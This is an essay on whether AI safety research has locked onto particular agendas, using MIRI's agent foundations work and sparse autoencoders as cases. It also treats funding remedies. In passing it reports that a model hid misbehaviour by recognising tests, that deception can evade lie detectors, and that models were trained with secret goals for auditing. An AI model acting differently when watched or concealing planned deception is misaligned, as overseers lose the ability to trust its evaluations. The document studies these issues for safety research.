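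Funders could run an experiment to test whether AI safety research is closed to outsiders or to different assumptions. Some reviewers would get the same proposal under different names, some with a record on LessWrong and others with an equally good record in another discipline. Other reviewers would get versions with the same author but different assumptions about what makes AI dangerous. If only the author's background affected the scores, the problem would be that the field is closed to outsiders. But if only the assumption mattered, inviting more outsiders would help little unless they brought different assumptions.

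Shared training is harder to assign at random, but admission to competitive programmes such as MATS comes close, because applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally able. If those who just got in went on to study a narrower range of questions than those who just missed, the programme would probably be making the field more uniform. Researchers could also give both groups the same forecasting questions and, once the answers were known, check which group's members made more similar errors.

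## Whether AI safety agendas have locked in, and what the historical cases recommend

Two research agendas in AI safety have a long enough record to check for lock-in. One tried to work out mathematically how an ideal agent would reason, and has largely given way to experiments on trained models. The other, interpretability, tries to read a model's internal computations. From late 2023, many of its researchers concentrated on a tool called the sparse autoencoder. In both cases, some of the people who had put the most effort into the work later said publicly that it had disappointed them.

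### From ideal agents to trained models

MIRI, the early safety organisation that Yudkowsky founded, dates its focus on the theory of ideal agents, which it called agent foundations, to 2013. Its researchers studied simplified agents on paper, asking, for example, how a machine should reason when none of the hypotheses it can consider is exactly true. They thought a lack of good concepts often held research back.

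In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a more practical project that sought new foundations for AI without relying on gradient descent, the standard training method. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes its director, Nate Soares, as saying that this project had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and in June 2024 it parted with the agent foundations team.

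MIRI therefore never made experiments on ordinary trained models its main work. In 2020 it expected its next research directions to be unlike those popular elsewhere. The field seems to have moved towards experiments mostly because other organisations formed around them, but nobody has counted how many theorists switched and how many experimenters were newcomers.

New evidence did play a part, but it didn't refute the theory. Soares could not tell whether the 2017 project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying ideas. He mainly complained that it was moving too slowly, given how soon he expected very capable AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then turned out more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, so they thought they had less time. The same models also gave experimenters something worth studying. These are reasons to stop pursuing a theory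 even if it is true.

Lack of money did not force the change. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. MIRI (2024) said in its end-of-year update that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019.

Career incentives may have mattered more across the wider field. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay critical of the field's direction, describes two imaginary researchers. Alice works on a hard problem, makes no progress, and either gives up or loses her funding. Bob works on an easy problem, gets results, and keeps both his motivation and his grants. The field can fill up with people like Bob even if nobody prefers easy problems. This mechanism is plausible, but the field would look the same from outside if Bob's problems were also the more useful ones.

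The theorists' later history shows how quickly an agenda can lose institutional support. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had considered other arrangements before deciding to part with the team. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become steadily more pessimistic about getting significant results in time. One reader asked why an organisation that now wanted governments to halt AI progress would drop research that a halt might allow time for. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a member of the team wrote that he had no grant after more than a month out of work and had opened a page where readers could pay for his research directly.

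So the field did not lock onto the theory of ideal agents, since its longest-standing backers withdrew their support. Whether the field has since locked onto experiments depends on whether the theory still deserves some work. When MIRI (2025) was raising money again, one employee gave his own opinion that the agent foundations team was "a slam dunk at the time" and that its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. One researcher's search for a grant doesn't prove that the theory is neglected. But agent theory is now in the position of a rival hypothesis. It has few funders and a thin recent record, which a grant committee could easily count against it.

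### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each step, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means anything by itself. Many researchers think the model represents each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many of the numbers, and that it can represent more concepts than there are numbers by letting the patterns overlap.

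A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that tries to separate the overlapping patterns. If $x$ is the list of activations, the SAE converts it into a much longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$f=\sigma(W_e x+b_e), \qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

Here $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and $\sigma$ sets weak entries of $f$ to zero. One common design trains the SAE to minimise

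$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\times\,(\text{number of entries of } f \text{ that are not zero})$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many entries of $f$ at once. Each entry is called a latent. If the method works, each latent corresponds to one feature that a person can recognise, such as a question mark or a reference to violence, and only a few latents are active for any piece of text.

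No one has a list of the true features in a language model, so for a long time researchers judged SAEs by how well they rebuilt the activations with few latents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that a lower but still substantial error was hard to interpret. Researchers also asked language models to describe individual latents and scored how well the descriptions predicted when each latent became active. The average of those scores can also be misleading. Suppose the activations are 4,000 numbers long and an SAE has 100,000 latents. Someone could make 96,000 of them respond to particular pairs of words and use the other 4,000 for all the reconstruction. Then 96 per cent of the latents would be easy to describe but would reveal nothing about how the model works.

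### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on the same team, tried using SAEs to detect from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful, a task that people outside interpretability would care about. The hard cases were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. They trained both on 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some innocent, then tested them on 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds. These included jailbreaks absent from training and harmful-looking prompts with an innocent purpose, such as a request to repeat a dangerous sentence in capital letters. They expected SAEs to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier using a few meaningful latents should be less likely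 to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A classifier using the single best latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents was almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

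The team also ran a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction seemed to lose some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless prompts, so a classifier could have done well just by looking for question marks. The researchers noticed this because one of the best SAE latents responded to question marks, and they corrected the data. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

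Smith and colleagues stressed that one task could not settle the matter. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of features, or their particular SAEs might have missed the right ones. They said they would not have changed course because of this result alone, but several other groups had found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAEs with simpler ones across many datasets and found that simple methods could match the SAEs even at spotting accidental patterns in data. The DeepMind team concluded that interpretability researchers had probably put too much effort into SAEs, and reduced its own basic research on them.

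### Why the correction came quickly

Researchers had been enthusiastic about SAEs for about a year and a half when these results appeared, whereas American geologists took more than thirty years to reconsider continental drift. A major reason for the difference is that the SAE tests were easier to run. Anyone with an open model and a few thousand prompts could compare an SAE with a linear probe, and both methods were tested on the same unfamiliar prompts.

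Even tests that took few resources needed someone willing to run them properly, and the people who did were insiders who had hoped for a different answer. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers compared them with a strong simple method, and says they "really wanted SAEs to win". That makes their result more believable than the same result from rivals would be.

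The DeepMind team was also free to change direction. Google DeepMind's essay says the company gives the team a lot of autonomy, and the team published its results as an informal post because it didn't think they would make a good paper. A doctoral student with three unfinished SAE papers would have had more to lose by switching. Cohesion may also have helped, since a small team that trusts its leaders can change direction together.

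But cohesion also makes the agreement weaker evidence. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, took part in both the team's study and Kantamneni's, so the two are less independent than they look. If a field abandons a method because a few respected people did, it could be making the mistake in Zollman's model, where everyone hears the same disappointing results and drops something that deserved more trials. Smith and colleagues wrote that it was extremely hard to distinguish the fixable faults of SAEs from the fundamental ones.

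The correction could also have come sooner. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later thought it had learned little about their promise in the first six months after the paper that popularized them. It attributed this to measuring reconstruction error instead of usefulness. We also can't tell from one team's change of priorities whether the whole field has changed, and nobody has published a count of the field's projects or grants before and after.

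### Interpretability in 2026

By July 2025 Nanda no longer hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models, according to the introduction to his interview with Rob Wiblin. In December his team set out a new approach, in which researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda summarised the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

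In the essay's main example, Anthropic found that the rate of misbehaviour in its existing tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey found an activation pattern connected with being tested. When they subtracted it, misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The team had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. DeepMind's researchers mention that subtracting the pattern might have disturbed other things too, but they think it unlikely in this case.

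Critics worry that researchers who judge work by its performance on tasks will stop trying to understand models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that interpretability methods take a lot of resources and have to compete with methods that don't use the model's internals. Interpretability work that outperforms those methods will survive whether or not it explains anything. Another critic, commenting on the DeepMind essay, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team partly agrees. Its members disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs, but they think curiosity already attracts more researchers to such work than its value justifies.

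Research on SAEs has continued, with more attention to what they can't do. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This is direct evidence that, at least in artificial data, an SAE can reconstruct the data well while missing most of its true features.

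In *Position*, a paper for the same conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are poor tools for acting on concepts researchers already know but good ones for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. This fits the question-mark episode, and DeepMind's team has come to much the same view. Researchers have published too much evidence against SAEs for the field to be locked onto them, and they are still arguing about where SAEs work, so the field has not dropped them too hastily either.

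### Fast tests and distant claims

In the SAE episode, researchers quickly tested a claim about current models, whereas a single trial in Alzheimer's research can take years. But the most important claims in AI safety are about systems that nobody has built yet, and tests on today's models may provide little evidence about them.

Akerlof and Michaillat's model of biased promotion gives a rough idea of how serious this could be. Suppose a safety method has a flaw that will make it fail on future systems. Let $s$ be the chance that the flaw already shows in current models, $t$ the chance that a test catches it if it does, and $\alpha$ the chance that the same test wrongly rejects a sound method. If the flaw doesn't show yet, the test treats the method like a sound one. The test then rejects flawed methods more often than sound ones by

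$$P-\alpha=s\,(t-\alpha)$$

With $t$ at 90 per cent and $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, the difference is 80 percentage points if every flaw shows early, but only 16 if one in five does. In the model, a 20 per cent bias towards like-minded colleagues lets a false hypothesis persist whenever the difference is below about 17 points. So excellent tests on current models might not protect the field from a false belief about future ones.

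These numbers are invented, and nobody knows $s$. But the Sonnet 4.5 example does show that a test can lose its power when the model changes, since the old tests would have given reassuring results for a bad reason. DeepMind's essay gives another example, a lie detector that works only when a model writes down that it is about to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss any deception the model planned without writing it down.

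The assumption most worth checking for lock-in is therefore that the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models closely enough for today's experiments to apply to them. DeepMind's team expects this to be true if such systems arrive soon. The assumption is broader than any one method, and so much current work depends on it that researchers could easily share it without noticing.

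There is some reason to doubt the assumption that language models will lead to human-level AI. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models. Two of the other experts thought researchers should concentrate on language models however likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist. That is a fair reason to work from the assumption, but it isn't evidence for it, and someone who works from it for years may come to believe it anyway.

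One argument against lock-in is that AI changes too fast for any agenda to become entrenched. MIRI changed its main line of work in 2013, 2017 and 2023. Sparse autoencoders went from fashionable to doubted in under two years. Every new generation of models makes some methods useless and raises questions that nobody has worked on, so researchers who want to be first have a strong reason to switch topics. Geologists in 1930 had no comparable reason to switch, because the continents they studied were barely changing.

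This argument works well for particular methods but less well for the assumptions behind them. Geologists disagreed over whether the earth was shrinking and replaced some of their theories, but most still assumed that continents do not move. AI safety researchers could likewise change methods every two years without questioning the assumptions those methods share. Fast change can even prevent a fair test, because researchers may drop a method before learning whether its faults could be fixed.

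The pace of AI development also affects how long the field can neglect rival ideas without serious harm. Soares criticized his own project on the grounds that the field works under a deadline. If very capable systems are only a few years away, three years of neglect could do as much damage as thirty did in geology.

### Remedies and the causes they treat

If the problem is weak evidence, the remedy is better tests. DeepMind's team learned more about SAEs from a few practical tasks than from a year of measuring reconstruction error, which is good evidence for testing tools on practical tasks. Tests of claims about future systems are harder to improve. One approach is to handicap the researchers. For example, they could imitate studying a system smarter than its users by showing a model's answers only to a weaker model and not reading them themselves. Another approach is to train a model to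 have a secret goal and ask researchers who don't know the goal to find it. Researchers have already succeeded in an exercise of this kind, though they had the training data, which contained suspicious documents that a good search could find.

Better tests take time to build, and researchers may learn to pass them without solving the real problem. A test probably isn't working if it never rejects a method its designers like. To see whether the tests help, researchers could predict in writing how each safety method will perform on the next generation of models, then compare the predictions with the results. Over several generations, this would give a rough estimate of $s$, the share of flaws that show up early.

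If the problem is concentrated money, more independent funders would help. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) got most of its money from one foundation, which it described as "disproportionately large" among its funders. It warned that it would have to set a higher bar for grants that drew on the foundation's limited attention. The agent theorists lost their jobs when the leaders of one organisation changed their minds, which shows why a second source of support matters. But new funders have to vet applicants again, and money from AI companies or their shareholders brings conflicts of interest.

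Independence among funders is better measured by how often one supports good projects that another has turned down than by how many funders there are. Drug companies made separate funding decisions but still converged on amyloid. A new funder whose grants closely match an existing funder's adds money but little independence.

A year's pay may not be enough to draw researchers to a topic they avoid for the sake of their careers. They need to know that a careful negative result will count when they apply for a permanent job. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes in its introduction how few negative results about SAEs others had published. The paper appeared at a leading conference, so such work can already earn credit, at least for researchers from well-known groups, as most of its authors were. Fields also learn less from failures that go unpublished. MIRI kept most of the research from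 its 2017 project private by default, so outsiders could learn that the project had failed but not much about why.

Rewarding negative results and replications would take skilled researchers' time, and a few unlucky replications could end work on a promising method too early. Funders could reduce that risk by paying for more than one attempt before they withdraw support. They could judge the policy by the share of widely used methods that an independent group has compared with a simple alternative, and by whether the people who do this work get hired. Akerlof and Michaillat's model suggests that hiring matters more, because a test doesn't change a field's beliefs if the people who hire ignore its results.

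If AI safety is closed to outsiders, the remedy is to fund salaries and computing time for people trained in other fields. The best evidence for this is indirect. Azoulay found that after a star scientist died, newcomers to the field wrote unusually influential papers, and Myers found that scientists need a lot of money to change topic. No experiment shows that paying outsiders improves AI safety research. Bringing them in would also take up the time of experienced researchers, who would have to explain the field without teaching newcomers to think exactly as they do. Letting newcomers choose their own questions, perhaps with a supervisor from their old discipline, should help them keep their own approach.

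A funder could test the scheme by running it partly as a lottery, drawing at random among applicants of about equal merit and comparing winners with losers two years later. The scheme would be working if the winners studied questions the field had been ignoring and established researchers then used their results. If the winners mostly joined existing projects, the scheme would only have made the field larger.

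### Keeping one grant of ten for an unpopular agenda

A funder that suspects lock-in but can't identify its cause still has to decide what to fund. Suppose it can make ten equal grants and has committed nine to the popular agenda. It must then choose whether to give the tenth to that agenda or to an unpopular one.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The popular agenda has a 60 per cent chance of being sound. If it isn't, none of its grants can succeed.
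- If it is sound, each grant has a 20 per cent chance of success, independent of the others.
- One success from either agenda solves the problem, and further successes add nothing.
- The unpopular grant succeeds with chance $r$, whether or not the popular agenda is sound.

Write $p$ for the 60 per cent and $q$ for the 20 per cent. A tenth popular grant helps only if the agenda is sound, the other nine fail and the tenth succeeds, which has a chance of $pq(1-q)^9$, or about 1.6 per cent. The unpopular grant helps if it succeeds and the nine fail. The nine have about a 48 per cent chance of failing, so its contribution is $0.48r$. The two choices are equally good when

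$$r=\frac{pq(1-q)^9}{1-p\left[1-(1-q)^9\right]}\approx 3.4\%$$

Each grant to the popular agenda has a 12 per cent chance of success by itself. The funder should still prefer the unpopular agenda if its chance is above 3.4 per cent, because nine other grants already support the popular one. The table shows how this result depends on the assumptions.

| Chance the popular agenda is sound | Chance each grant succeeds if it is | A popular grant's own chance | Break-even chance for the unpopular grant |
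|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 20% | 6% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% | 11% |
| 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row gives a reason not to diversify by habit. When success is rare, nine grants are far from exhausting the popular agenda, so the unpopular grant has to be almost as promising as another popular one to be worth funding. The same is true if every success is worth as much as the first. In the 90 per cent row, the unpopular grant is a poor bet unless it has a fairly good chance of success, because the problem will probably be solved without it.

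The break-even chance in that row falls from 11 to about 2.4 per cent if the unpopular agenda works only when the popular one is unsound, because the nine grants are then certain to fail in every case where the tenth could help. A funder should therefore prefer a rival that would succeed where the popular agenda fails over one that shares its assumptions. Agent theory might qualify if future systems are unlike language models, but Soares and Yudkowsky, who set up MIRI's agent foundations team, came to doubt that the work could produce results in time.

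If the unpopular project needs 50 per cent more money to hire and equip people, the break-even chance in the first row rises to roughly 5 per cent. If another funder already supports the unpopular agenda, a second grant will add less than the first.

The hardest number to estimate is $r$. Reviewers who work on the popular agenda may put it at 1 per cent because the idea is unfamiliar, while the idea's supporters may put it at 30 per cent because they have spent years on it. The funder only needs to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below the break-even point. It could ask several people with no stake in either agenda to estimate it separately, and agree with the researchers beforehand on what result after two or three years would justify another grant.
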